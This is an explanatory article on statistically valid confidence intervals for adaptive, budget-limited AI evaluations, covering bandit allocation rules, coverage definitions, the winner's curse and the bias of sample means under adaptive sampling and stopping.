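# Valid confidence intervals when AI evaluation budget follows interim results

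## Testing several AI systems on a limited budget

An AI evaluation runs a system on a set of test problems and records how often it succeeds. Evaluators usually have more than one system to test. They may want to choose between models from several companies, or between a hundred prompts for the same model, and they can pay for only a limited number of tests. If some candidates do badly early on, evaluators can stop testing them and spend the rest of the money on the stronger ones. Testing in which earlier results decide what to test next is called adaptive evaluation. It can find the best system for a small fraction of the cost of testing every candidate in full. But the usual formula for a score's error margin assumes that the number of tests did not depend on the results, and adaptive evaluation violates that assumption.

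Much of the interest in adaptive testing comes from the price of running AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) reports that a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and reasoning, can cost up to $2,829, and that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent roughly $40,000 to compare nine models on nine benchmarks. The GAIA figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) and is the price of the most expensive GAIA run in the leaderboard's data, before any discount for caching. The median run cost $140 for 165 questions.

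Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, got 21,730 rollouts (each one attempt by one agent at one task) for $40,000. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-navigation benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Costs also vary widely between systems. On the leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* results page, the cheapest of 23 runs cost $4.97 and the most expensive cost $1,686.07, on the same questions. The leaderboard's data have since grown to 29,923 rollouts across 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but many combinations of model, benchmark and agent software are still missing because of the expense.

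Simpler benchmarks are cheaper, but their cost still grows with the number of systems tested. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it costs almost $800 to run 153 models through AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which another model judges the answers. Slides by Zhou and colleagues illustrate the adaptive alternative with three systems and five questions. After three questions each, two of the systems have three right answers and the third has none. Dropping the third system and finishing the other two, which score four and three out of five, takes 13 tests instead of 15. The saving is trivial in this example but becomes significant with a hundred systems and a thousand questions.

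### Scores and error margins

A *system* is the candidate being tested, either a model alone or a model with its prompt, tools and settings. Researchers who study multi-armed bandits, the problem of dividing a limited number of trials among uncertain options, call it an *arm*. An *item* is one test unit, such as a benchmark question, an agent task, an attack attempt or a head-to-head comparison. Running system i on item j yields a *score* Sᵢⱼ, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. With m systems and n items, the scores form a table of m rows and n columns, and an evaluator with a budget of T tests observes T of its cells.

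The *true score* of system i is the average of its whole row,

μᵢ = (Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₙ) / n,

or, where the items stand for some wider population, the average over that population. The evaluator does not know μᵢ and estimates it with the average of the cells seen so far. An *allocation rule* decides which system, and sometimes which item, comes next. The *history* is everything the evaluator has observed before that decision: which systems ran, on what, with what scores. An allocation rule is adaptive if its decisions depend on the scores in the history.

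To compute the ordinary 95% confidence interval for one system, the evaluator draws k items at random from a much larger pool, finds the share p of correct answers, and calculates the standard error √(p(1 − p)/k), which measures how much p would vary from one random draw of items to another. The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above. With 250 correct answers on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.0224, so the margin is about 4.4 percentage points and the interval runs from 45.6% to 54.4%. The 95% means that if the evaluator repeated the procedure many times with fresh items, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score. Statisticians call that percentage the interval's coverage.

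The calculation assumes that the evaluator chose 500 items in advance and would have kept to that number whatever the scores. But the sample size depends on the scores if the system got 500 items because it was leading after 100, or if the evaluator stopped at 500 because the average had just reached a pleasing level. The derivation of the 1.96 does not account for this dependence.

By this formula, halving a margin takes four times as many tests. If ten systems share 1,000 tests equally, each gets 100, and a system that gets 50% correct has a margin of 9.8 points. That is more precision than needed for a system 40 points behind the leader but far too little to separate two systems three points apart, so evaluators want to shift tests toward systems with close scores.

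### How allocation rules work

In uniform testing, the baseline, every system gets T/m tests and the evaluator picks the system with the highest average score. The evaluator can draw cells of the table at random, or draw one item at a time and run every system on it. Neither version uses the interim scores. Zhou and colleagues found that on some data sets, uniform testing had to fill at least 90% of the table before it reliably picked the right system.

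Successive rejects is the method closest to what a sensible person would do by hand. The evaluator divides the budget into phases, tests the remaining systems equally often within each phase, and drops the one with the lowest average at the end of the phase. The schedule is set before testing starts, and the results determine only which systems are dropped. With four systems and 400 tests, the standard schedule gives each system 63 tests before the first cut, then brings the remaining three to 84 each and the last two to 126 each, for 399 tests in total. Uniform testing would have given each finalist 100. This advantage grows with the number of weak systems.

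*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) adds one change, giving all the systems still in the running the same items, and calls the resulting method Synchronized Successive Rejects. This helps because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If two systems each get half the items right and answer separate random items, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 per pair of tests. If they answer the same items and disagree on only a fifth of them, the variance is 0.2, so the evaluator needs 40% as many tests to measure the difference with the same precision. The method has no settings to tune, and its guarantees improve as the systems become more alike.

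UCB-E, which Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck published in 2010, does without phases and makes a new decision after every test. (The letters UCB stand for upper confidence bound.) Each system i has an index,

Bᵢ = (average score so far) + √(a / kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of tests it has had and a is a constant that sets how much the rule explores. The index is infinite for a system without any tests, so every candidate gets at least one. At each step the evaluator takes the system with the highest index, draws at random an item that it has not yet seen, scores the answer and updates the index. When the budget runs out, the system with the highest average is the pick.

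Suppose a = 1. System A has answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, so its index is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80. System B has answered 10 of 16 correctly. Its average is lower, but its index is 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875, so B gets the next test. If B then gives two wrong answers in a row, it has 10 right out of 18 and its index falls to about 0.79. The next test goes to A, and B's average stays at 56% unless A's index later drops below B's.

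A theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that UCB-E picks the best system. Let H₁ be the sum, over all systems except the best, of one divided by the squared gap to the best system's true score. Many close rivals make H₁ large. In the version that Zhou and colleagues state, the probability is at least 1 − 2Tm·exp(−(T − m)/(18H₁)), provided that the evaluator sets a to a particular value that depends on H₁. The exponential term means that errors become rare quickly as the budget grows, but the bound is of little use here. On the easiest of their six data sets, H₁ is 966, and the formula gives a value far below zero even with a budget large enough to fill the entire table of 154 systems and 805 items. An evaluator also does not know H₁ beforehand, and the experiments used a = 1. The case for UCB-E in AI evaluation therefore rests on how it performs in practice.

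The paper's second algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, uses predicted scores as well as observed ones. LRF stands for low-rank factorization, which fills in a table by assuming that its structure is simple. In the rank-one form that worked best, each system and each item has one number, and the product of the two predicts the score. The evaluator first scores a random 5% of the table's cells, then fits 64 such models, each with some of the observed scores left out at random. Uncertainty is high where the 64 predictions for a cell disagree. The next test goes to the system with the highest optimistic estimate, on the item where its predicted score is least certain. The rule therefore chooses items as well as systems, and the final averages mix real scores with predicted ones.

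Thompson sampling randomizes the choice of which system to test next. The evaluator keeps a probability distribution for each system's true score, draws one random value from each distribution, and tests the system with the highest draw. For right-or-wrong items, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has parameters 1 + s and 1 + f after s successes and f failures, starting from a uniform prior. If one system has seven right out of ten and another has five out of ten, the second has roughly a one in five chance of being tested next. Every system always has some chance of being chosen, and the evaluator can calculate that chance. Under UCB-E, the system with the highest index is certain to be tested next unless there is a tie.

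None of these rules accounts for the fact that one system may cost a hundred times as much to test as another. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, include this cost in their method, GittinsEval. The method treats each system separately, as if the evaluator could stop testing it at any time and take a guaranteed score of α instead. Further tests are worth their cost if α is low, but not if it is high. The Gittins index is the smallest α at which stopping is the best choice. It is high for a system that looks good, that is still uncertain enough for new results to matter, or that is cheap to run.

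The calculation needs a model of how beliefs change. Xie and colleagues start every system at an expected score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and treat the average of each batch of items as a measurement with normally distributed noise. If a system gets six out of eight right in its first batch, its expected score moves to about 0.64 and the standard deviation falls to 0.13. The value of continuing after batch t, when the expected score is s and each batch costs c, is

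Vₜ(s; α) = max{α, −c + the expected value of Vₜ₊₁},

with max{s, α} once the system has completed the benchmark. Solving this backwards from the last batch gives the index. It turns out to equal s minus a correction that depends on the cost and on the number of batches but not on the scores, so a computer can tabulate the corrections beforehand, and each decision during testing is a matter of looking one up.

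The evaluator tests the unfinished system with the highest index and stops when a system that has completed the benchmark has the highest index overall. Under the model, if the systems are independent and only completed systems can be recommended, no other policy achieves a better expected balance of final score against cost. In practice, Xie and colleagues relax the last condition by letting the evaluator recommend, at any time, the system with the highest expected score minus one standard deviation, whether or not it has completed the benchmark. They state that the optimality result is not guaranteed to hold for an arbitrary real table of scores.

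### What the rules save

Researchers usually test allocation rules by replay. They take a table of existing results for every system on every item, hide the results, and let the rule uncover them one at a time. Since the full table shows which system is best, they can count how often the rule finds it.

Zhou and colleagues did this with six tables from AlpacaEval, GSM8K (school mathematics) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), with 103 to 205 systems in each and 50 random repetitions. Their two adaptive algorithms, UCB-E and a low-rank version of it, found the top system with 5–15% of the usual resources. The difference from non-adaptive baselines was largest on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo left out, since that model was also the judge and clearly won when included. Both algorithms always found the best remaining system with 8% of the table, while the baselines needed 80–90%. UCB-E was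 slightly better on the easy tables. On the hard ones, where the candidates were different prompts for the same model and had similar scores, the low-rank version reduced the evaluations needed by about a further 10% of the table.

In these figures, a pick counts as "the best" if its full score is within 0.1 or 1 percentage point of the winner's, or if the difference between them is not statistically significant, depending on the variant of the measure. This loose definition is reasonable for a practitioner choosing a system to deploy, since one that nearly ties the winner is about as good.

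Lyu and colleagues report that Synchronized Successive Rejects had a lower average error rate than every baseline across 15 standard benchmarks and needed the smallest budget for reliable identification in the worst case. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and its conference summary reports a threefold saving. This figure and the 85–95% figure can't be used to rank the methods because they are based on different baselines and benchmarks.

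Xie and colleagues presented the Gittins policy at an ICML workshop the same year and extended it in September. They measure simple regret, the gap between the full score of the best system and that of the recommended one, so recommending a system that is almost as good as the best counts as a small error. Their benchmarks again include GSM8K, PIQA and AlpacaEval, plus 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU with 1,500 candidates each (15 models times 100 prompt templates). GittinsEval often came close to zero regret with 1–2% of the budget needed for exhaustive testing, and its stopping rule typically ended the run at 1–10%. Its lead over UCB-E and similar rules was clearest on MMLU, where there are many candidates and the budget per candidate is tiny.

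Some of that lead probably comes from information that an evaluator would not have. Xie and colleagues matched the stronger variant's prior to the difficulty of each benchmark, using the same tables they then tested on. They note that in real use the prior would have to come from related tasks or a separate calibration sample. They also tuned the batch sizes and the cost scale on the same benchmarks. On GSM8K and PIQA, with equal costs for all systems, ordinary Thompson sampling did about as well as the stronger variant. Which good adaptive rule an evaluator chooses seems to matter less than whether they use one at all, at least when many candidates are weak.

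All these results measure how well a rule chooses a system. That may be enough for someone who only has to decide which model to deploy, but evaluators generally also publish scores, and readers expect those to come with an error margin. In the three-system example from the slides, the dropped system scores zero out of three, although it would have got one of the five questions right. The winner was tested on more questions because its early results were good. Even if a rule finds the best system in every one of 50 trials, that doesn't show whether the averages it produces can be given a valid error margin.

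## What a valid interval must cover

"The best system's score" can mean several quantities, and an interval valid for one may be wrong for another. Suppose three systems have true scores μ_A = 0.70, μ_B = 0.68 and μ_C = 0.55, which the evaluator does not know. In the evaluation, A averages 0.69, B averages 0.73 and C averages 0.52, so the evaluator reports B as the best. Let î be the selected system (here B) and i_max the system with the highest true score (here A).

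| Target | In symbols | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True score of a system named in advance, say C | μ_C | 0.55 |
| True score of the selected system | μ_î | 0.68 |
| Highest true score among all candidates | μ_max = max(μ_A, μ_B, μ_C) | 0.70 |
| Gap between the two highest true scores | Δ = μ_max − second-highest μ | 0.02 |
| Identity of the best system | i_max | A |
| True rank of the selected system | 1 + number of systems with a true score above μ_î | 2 |

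The true score of the selected system is an unusual target because it depends on the data. It is 0.68 in this run and would have been 0.70 if A had come out ahead. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) constructs intervals for this quantity and distinguishes it from the highest true score, μ_max. An interval for μ_max shows how good the best candidate is but generally doesn't identify that candidate.

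The observed gap between first and second place is easy to misread because it can't be negative, even when the evaluator has the order wrong. For example, B might lead A by four points in the observed scores but really be two points worse.

Evaluators who search for a good prompt and deploy whatever the search returns may instead want to know what score to expect on fresh tasks if they ran the whole search again and deployed the result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers this quantity, which in the notation above is the average of μ_î over repetitions. If A wins 60% of the runs and B wins 40%, the average is 0.692, which is not the true score of any of the three systems.

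All of these scores also depend on whether the items are a fixed benchmark or a sample from a wider population. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, calls the two kinds of score benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same question and has answered all 500 questions of a benchmark, half of them correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy, the score it would get on the whole universe of similar questions, has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Among 22 language models, NIST found pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

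### Coverage for one system, for all systems and for the winner

Let Cᵢ be the interval that a method produces for system i. A claim of 95% coverage can then mean any of the following:

- **For one system:** P(μᵢ ∈ Cᵢ) ≥ 0.95 for each system i taken separately.
- **Simultaneous:** P(μᵢ ∈ Cᵢ for every i) ≥ 0.95.
- **Marginal, or on average over selections:** P(μ_î ∈ C_î) ≥ 0.95.
- **Conditional on the winner:** P(μᵢ ∈ Cᵢ, given that î = i) ≥ 0.95 for every system i that could win.

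The ordinary 95% interval is meant to cover the true score of a system chosen before seeing the results, and it can cover the winner's much less often. Suppose ten systems have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's interval misses whenever its average is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The probability that none of the ten averages is that high is 0.975¹⁰, so the interval covers the winner's true score about 78% of the time. With a hundred tied systems, coverage falls to 8%. With two it is still 95%, but in nearly all the misses the whole interval lies above the true score.

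Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) plotted coverage for 2, 10 and 50 options in an earlier version of their paper and found the same pattern. In the later version, they ran a simulation based on a job-training trial at 13 sites, and the ordinary 95% interval covered the true effect at the selected site less than 82% of the time. More data helps if one option is clearly ahead, but Andrews and colleagues point out that at any sample size, a near-tie can be close enough to make the ordinary interval unreliable.

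Simultaneous coverage solves this problem, because if all the intervals are right, the winner's is too. The simplest way to get it is to divide the permitted error rate equally among the systems. With three systems, each gets a 98.3% interval instead of a 95% one.

Conditional coverage also implies marginal coverage, but not the other way round. Suppose A wins 90% of the runs and B wins 10%. A method might cover the winner's score in 99% of the runs that A wins but only 59% of those that B wins. Its marginal coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, which greatly overstates the coverage for someone who has just seen B win. We should expect this sort of imbalance because a weak system usually needs luck to win. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that even simultaneous coverage gives no conditional guarantee.

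Conditioning can reverse the direction of the error. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) considers a firm that tests a prototype until its average revenue crosses an upper boundary or the trial period ends. Over all trials, the average is too high. In the trials where the average never crosses the boundary and the firm discards the prototype, it is too low.

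Conditional coverage, the stronger guarantee, can require much wider intervals. When Andrews and colleagues selected neighborhoods by estimated economic mobility, ordinary intervals averaged 1.13 percentile points wide, compared with 3.58 for intervals with marginal coverage and 21.46 for those with conditional coverage. They recommend marginal coverage unless there is a specific reason to condition on the winner.

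Someone who publishes a list of winners, such as a top ten, can use a looser standard that requires at least 95% of the listed intervals, on average, to contain their true scores. The expected share of intervals that miss is called the false coverage rate.

### One look or many, small samples or large

Each of these guarantees can apply at one planned sample size or at every sample size. If Cₜ is the interval after t tests, the ordinary guarantee is P(μ ∈ Cₜ) ≥ 0.95 for a t chosen in advance. The time-uniform guarantee is

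P(μ ∈ Cₜ for every t) ≥ 0.95.

This is equivalent to 95% coverage at any stopping time, meaning any moment the evaluator picks using only the results so far. A series of intervals with this property is a confidence sequence. In *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) simulated an experiment with up to 10,000 observations and 90% intervals. The probability of having missed the true value at least once started at 10% and grew quickly for the ordinary interval, but never exceeded 10% for the confidence sequence.

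An evaluator can combine time-uniform and simultaneous coverage by computing a confidence sequence at level 1 − 0.05/m for each of m systems. This gives a 95% probability that every interval contains its system's true score at every sample size. The winner's interval is then valid however the evaluator chose the winner and whenever testing stopped, provided that each sequence remains valid when earlier scores decide which system to test next.

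Some coverage guarantees hold at every sample size, but the ordinary interval's guarantee holds only in the limit as the sample grows, so the interval can fail badly in small samples. If a system gets 20 out of 20 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A system with a true score of 97% gets all 20 right more than half the time, so its nominal 95% interval covers the true score only about 46% of the time. Adaptive testing makes this a practical problem because it leaves weak systems with very few tests. If a system is dropped after three wrong answers, the ordinary formula gives it a score of zero with no margin of error.

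### Naming the best system and measuring its score

Many adaptive methods aim to maximize P(î = i_max), the probability of naming the best system. Tolochinsky and colleagues report that their method, PULSE, needs up to 46% fewer tests than UCB-E to raise this probability to 95%. But naming the best system with 95% probability does not give an interval for its score. An evaluator who records only which of two systems gave the better answer can rank all the systems with near certainty without knowing whether the best one gets 30% or 90% of questions right.

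Picking the best system and estimating a score also require different amounts of data. If two systems have true scores of 80% and 50%, 30 random questions each are enough to pick the better one about 99% of the time, but the ordinary margin on its score is still about 14 points. When the scores are close, picking the best system is the harder task. In the three-system example, about 335 questions would bring the ordinary margin for B down to five points, if the evaluator had named B in advance. Putting A ahead of B in 95% of runs would take about 2,900 separate random questions for each. If the two were exactly tied, no number of questions would be enough, because there would be no single best system.

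Reliably identifying the best system helps once each system has a valid interval. The winner's interval can then miss only if the evaluator picked the wrong system or if the best system's own interval missed. If each of these has a probability of at most 5%, the winner's interval has at least 90% coverage. However, the validity of the individual intervals must be proved separately. Tolochinsky and colleagues prove a finite-sample error bound, but only for one fixed model at one fixed step, with a given number of tests. In an adaptive evaluation, both the winner and its number of tests depend on the scores, so an interval for the winner must also account for both.

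### Regret and the winner's curse

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, introduced simple regret, the measure that Xie and colleagues used for GittinsEval. In symbols:

regret = μ_max − μ_î.

In the example, B is 0.02 worse than the best system and C is 0.15 worse, although choosing either counts equally as a failure to name the best system. In one of their illustrations, a cosmetics company tries several formulas for a cream before selling one. The company cares about the quality of the cream it sells, and a poor formula in the trial costs it only the price of the test. Testing AI systems before deployment is much the same.

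The formula for regret does not include the reported score, so a procedure can have low regret and still badly overstate the winner's score. Suppose ten systems all have a true score of 50% and each answers 100 random questions. Regret is zero whichever system wins. But each system's average has a standard error of five points, and the highest of ten independent normal errors is on average about 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winner's reported score averages about 57.7%.

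Evaluators can't calculate their own regret either, since they know neither μ_max nor μ_î. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls regret an "unverifiable" measure, because the algorithm doesn't have to certify how well it has done. Regret could be calculated in the replay experiments only because the complete table of scores was available.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show how regret and overstatement are related. If X_î is the observed average of the selected system, they define

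selected winner's curse = X_î − μ_î,

global winner's curse = X_î − μ_max.

The first compares the reported score with the true score of the system that the evaluator picked, and the second with the highest true score available. Subtracting one from the other cancels X_î and leaves

selected winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

In the three-system example, the selected curse is 0.73 − 0.68 = 0.05, the global curse is 0.73 − 0.70 = 0.03, and their difference, 0.02, is the regret.

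The identity also holds for averages over many runs. If an evaluator tests only A and B, on 100 separate random questions each, they pick B about 38% of the time. Expected regret is the gap times the probability of the wrong pick, or about 0.8 points. On average, the winner's reported score exceeds its own true score by 2.5 points and the best true score by 1.7 points.

Since X_î cancels, the same subtraction works for any corrected score the evaluator might report instead. No correction can therefore be right on average for both μ_î and μ_max unless expected regret is zero. In simulations, Berman and colleagues compared corrections by regret and by their bias, squared error and coverage for each target, and none did best throughout. The uncorrected average was best for minimizing regret because it uses all the data to pick the winner, but it had a large upward bias when the options were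 tied or nearly tied.

### What different evaluators need

A company that tests several systems once and deploys the winner needs low regret. That is all it needs if it would deploy the winner whatever its exact score. If it also has to decide whether the winner is worth its price, it needs an interval for μ_î. Marginal coverage is usually enough for that interval because the company will use whichever system wins.

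If the company already has a system in use, the target is the difference between μ_î and that system's true score. Berman and colleagues place this case under the global winner's curse. The selected curse seems a better fit, since the company would deploy the selected challenger, which may not be the best one. The interval also describes a choice already made, so if the company dislikes the corrected interval and switches to the runner-up, it has changed the selection rule. Andrews and colleagues warn that this calls for a new correction.

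A regulator usually has to judge a particular system. If the regulator named it before seeing any scores, coverage for one system is enough. If the system is under review because it won, conditional coverage is more appropriate. Bakshi and colleagues give the example of assessing a drug because it came out ahead in a clinical trial. A guarantee that averages over the other drugs that might have won doesn't ensure coverage for the one that did. The regulator also usually cares more about a population of tasks, or a stated mix of attacks, than about one fixed benchmark.

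A regulator who wants to know how well the best available system can do something dangerous needs μ_max, and so has to account for the global curse. In the example, an upper limit of 0.69 would be correct for B but too low for A. Simultaneous intervals work here because the highest of their upper limits is also an upper limit for μ_max.

A recurring leaderboard has the most demanding coverage requirements. It reports many systems and adds results over time, and readers may look at any entry on any day, so its intervals need coverage that is both simultaneous and time-uniform. Its rankings also need intervals for the differences between systems, as well as for their scores. Narrower claims require less. Marginal coverage may be enough to report whether the top score has risen since the last edition, regardless of which system holds it. Regret matters more to readers who choose a system from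 the leaderboard than to its operators, who deploy nothing.

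## How interim results bias a system's average score

The ordinary confidence interval is centered on a system's average score, so it works only if that average, itself averaged over many repetitions of the evaluation, would match the system's true mean score. In an adaptive evaluation, it usually doesn't. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) traces this bias to three decisions that can depend on the scores: which system to test next (adaptive sampling), when to stop testing (adaptive stopping) and which system to report (adaptive choosing). Any one of these can bias the average on its own. In typical evaluations, adaptive sampling pushes the average down, while adaptive stopping and adaptive choosing push it up.

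### Optimistic decisions

Shin and colleagues separate the three effects by imagining that every score exists before the evaluation begins. Each system has a column of results, and the evaluator uncovers the next entry each time they test that system. Suppose we change one entry in system A's column from a fail to a pass, keep everything else the same (including any coin flips), and run the evaluation again.

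- A sampling rule is **optimistic** if the change never reduces the number of tests that A has had by any given moment.
- A stopping rule is optimistic if the change never makes the evaluation last longer.
- A choosing rule is optimistic if the change never costs A its place as the reported system.

Greedy testing (always testing the current leader), standard upper-confidence-bound rules, and Thompson sampling with the usual priors are common optimistic sampling rules. Stopping once an average crosses an upper limit is optimistic stopping, and reporting the system with the highest average is optimistic choosing.

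Optimistic sampling lowers averages because it corrects lucky starts more than unlucky ones. If system A happens to do well on its first few items, the rule gives it more tests, and the new scores pull its average back toward its true value. After an unlucky start, A gets few further tests, so its average stays too low.

Optimistic stopping instead biases the average upward. A lucky start ends the evaluation while the average is still too high, but after an unlucky start the evaluation continues, and the extra tests correct the average. Optimistic choosing raises the reported score without changing any system's average, because a system is more likely to win when it has been lucky (the winner's curse).

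### The covariance formula

The size of the bias from sampling and stopping follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of tests a system gets, S the sum of its scores and M = S/N its average. The evaluator decides to run each test before seeing its result, so each test adds μ to the sum on average, whatever has happened so far. It follows that

E[S] = μ·E[N],

even if the evaluator used earlier scores to decide how large N should be. This is a version of Wald's identity, a standard result about sums with a random number of terms. Since S = M·N, the covariance of the average and the number of tests is

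Cov(M, N) = E[M·N] − E[M]·E[N] = μ·E[N] − E[M]·E[N].

Dividing by E[N] and rearranging gives

bias = E[M] − μ = −Cov(M, N) / E[N].

Shin and colleagues prove this for any sampling rule and any stopping rule. The result holds for a system chosen in advance, provided that each test is an independent draw from the same population, the system gets at least one test, and its expected number of tests is finite. Jack Bowden and Lorenzo Trippa had derived a similar expression in 2017 for evaluations of fixed length.

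The average is biased downward if high averages tend to go with many tests, because the covariance is then positive. It is biased upward if high averages tend to go with few tests, as they do under optimistic stopping. There is no bias if the number of tests is unrelated to the average.

The identity also shows that the individual test results are not biased. If a thousand evaluators ran the same adaptive procedure and pooled all their tests of A, the pooled pass rate would be close to A's true score. Averaging their thousand separate pass rates would give a biased estimate, because an evaluator who dropped A after two tests would count as much as one who ran two hundred.

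### Two equal systems and three tests

Suppose systems A and B each pass half of all items. The evaluator gives each system one random item, then gives a third item to whichever system is ahead, or tosses a coin if they are level. There are four equally likely outcomes for the first two items:

| First results | Third item goes to | A's expected average | Expected value of the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
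| Both pass | A or B, by coin toss | 0.875 | 1 |
| A passes, B fails | A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A fails, B passes | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both fail | A or B, by coin toss | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| **Mean of the four** | | **0.4375** | **0.6875** |

In the first row, A's average stays at 1 if B gets the third item. If A gets it, A ends on 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an expected average of 0.75. These two cases are equally likely, so A's expected average for the row is 0.875. Whichever system doesn't get the third item still has an average of 1, so the higher of the two averages is always 1. In the third row, A has failed its only item and gets no more, so its average stays at 0. By symmetry, B's expected average is also 0.4375.

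The covariance formula gives the same answer. A gets one test or two with equal probability, so E[N] = 1.5. The expected number of passes is E[M·N] = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The covariance is then 0.75 − 0.4375 × 1.5 = 0.09375, and the bias is −0.09375/1.5 = −0.0625, which equals 0.4375 − 0.5.

Both systems' averages are too low on average, but the reported winner's is too high because reporting only the winner leaves out each system's average in the runs it loses. A wins half of the runs. Its expected average is 0.6875 in the runs it wins, which is an overestimate, and 0.1875 in the runs it loses. Over all runs, its expected average is therefore 0.4375, which is an underestimate.

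We can separate the two effects by considering what would happen if a coin toss always decided which system gets the third item. Each system's expected average would be 0.5, and the higher of the two averages would have an expected value of 0.75. Choosing the winner therefore overstates its score by 0.25. Giving the third item to the leader instead reduces that overstatement by only 0.0625, or a quarter.

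### Stopping at the first success

Adaptive stopping can bias an average even with a single system. Suppose an evaluator keeps testing until the system succeeds for the first time, then reports the share of tests that succeeded. If the success came on test N, the reported rate is 1/N. With a true rate of 0.5, the evaluator reports 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, 33% an eighth of the time, and so on. The expected report is

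0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.125 × 1/3 + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

An evaluator who attacks a system until an attack works, then reports one divided by the number of attempts, will on average overstate the system's vulnerability. Shin and colleagues give the average report as μ·ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), where μ is the true success rate. If the true rate is 10%, the average report is about 26%, and the relative error grows as successes become rarer.

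The covariance formula also applies here. The average times the number of tests is always 1. At a true rate of 0.5, the expected average is 0.693 and the expected number of tests is 2, so their covariance is 1 − 0.693 × 2 = −0.386, and the bias is 0.386/2 ≈ 0.19.

This is an extreme case of a general result that Norman Starr and Michael Woodroofe proved in 1968. If an evaluator stops when the average first crosses any upper boundary set in advance, the average at that moment is biased upward, provided that it is certain to cross eventually. If an evaluator tests two systems, A and B, alternately and stops when A is far enough ahead, A's average is biased upward and B's downward, and both biases exaggerate A's lead.

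Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) add a fourth source of bias, which they call rewinding, in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*. After the evaluation ends, the analyst reports the average from an earlier point, such as when it peaked.

### Does adaptive testing understate or overstate scores?

Before Shin and colleagues' work, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved the downward bias in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* for sampling rules that meet two conditions. The first, called Exploit, is that if the rule would test a system next, it would still do so if that system's average were higher and everything else were the same. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that if the rule doesn't pick a system, that system's scores don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, at any fixed total number of tests,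 no system's expected average is above its true score. The two are equal only if the number of tests a system gets doesn't depend on its own scores. With only two systems, the first condition is enough.

Nie and colleagues give a three-test example like the one above, except that ties always go to the first system. The bias is −½·μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for the first system and −½·μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for the second. When both true scores are 0.5, each bias is −0.0625, as in the earlier example.

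The better system can have the larger bias. With true scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the first system's average is 3.6 points too low and the second's is 0.8 points too low. The first system loses the third test only if it fails its first item and the second passes. Since the second usually passes, the first system's own result often decides whether it gets the third test. The second system rarely gets that test whatever its own result, because the first usually passes and wins any tie. A system's bias therefore grows with how strongly its early scores affect the number of further tests it gets.

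Shin and colleagues accept the theorem but call the paper's title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". The theorem covers one fixed system after a fixed number of tests. Practitioners are more likely to look at the winning system, perhaps after stopping the tests when the answer seemed clear. If they have read that adaptive data are biased downward, they may take the winner's score as a cautious estimate and then find that the system performs worse than expected when they deploy it.

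The objection is a fair warning about how people will read the result, but the two papers don't contradict each other. Nie and colleagues note in their discussion that the best-looking option's average is likely to be too high. They add that this is compatible with their theorem because a different option may look best in each run.

Shin and colleagues also give a condition that covers sampling, stopping and choosing together. In the reported average, each of A's scores has a weight of 1/N if the evaluator reports A and zero if they report another system. The reported average is biased upward if raising one of A's scores can never lower that weight, and downward if raising a score can never increase it. When all three decisions depend on the scores, the weight may move in either direction, so knowing that each decision looks optimistic isn't enough to tell whether the total bias is upward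 or downward.

The well-known method lil' UCB, which Kevin Jamieson and colleagues published in 2014, keeps testing whichever system has the highest upper confidence bound, stops when one system has had many more tests than all the others together, and reports that system. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported system's average is never biased downward, whatever the number of systems and the distributions of their scores. They expect the same of any efficient method for finding the best system, since a higher score should let it pick the same system with fewer tests, but they don't prove this.

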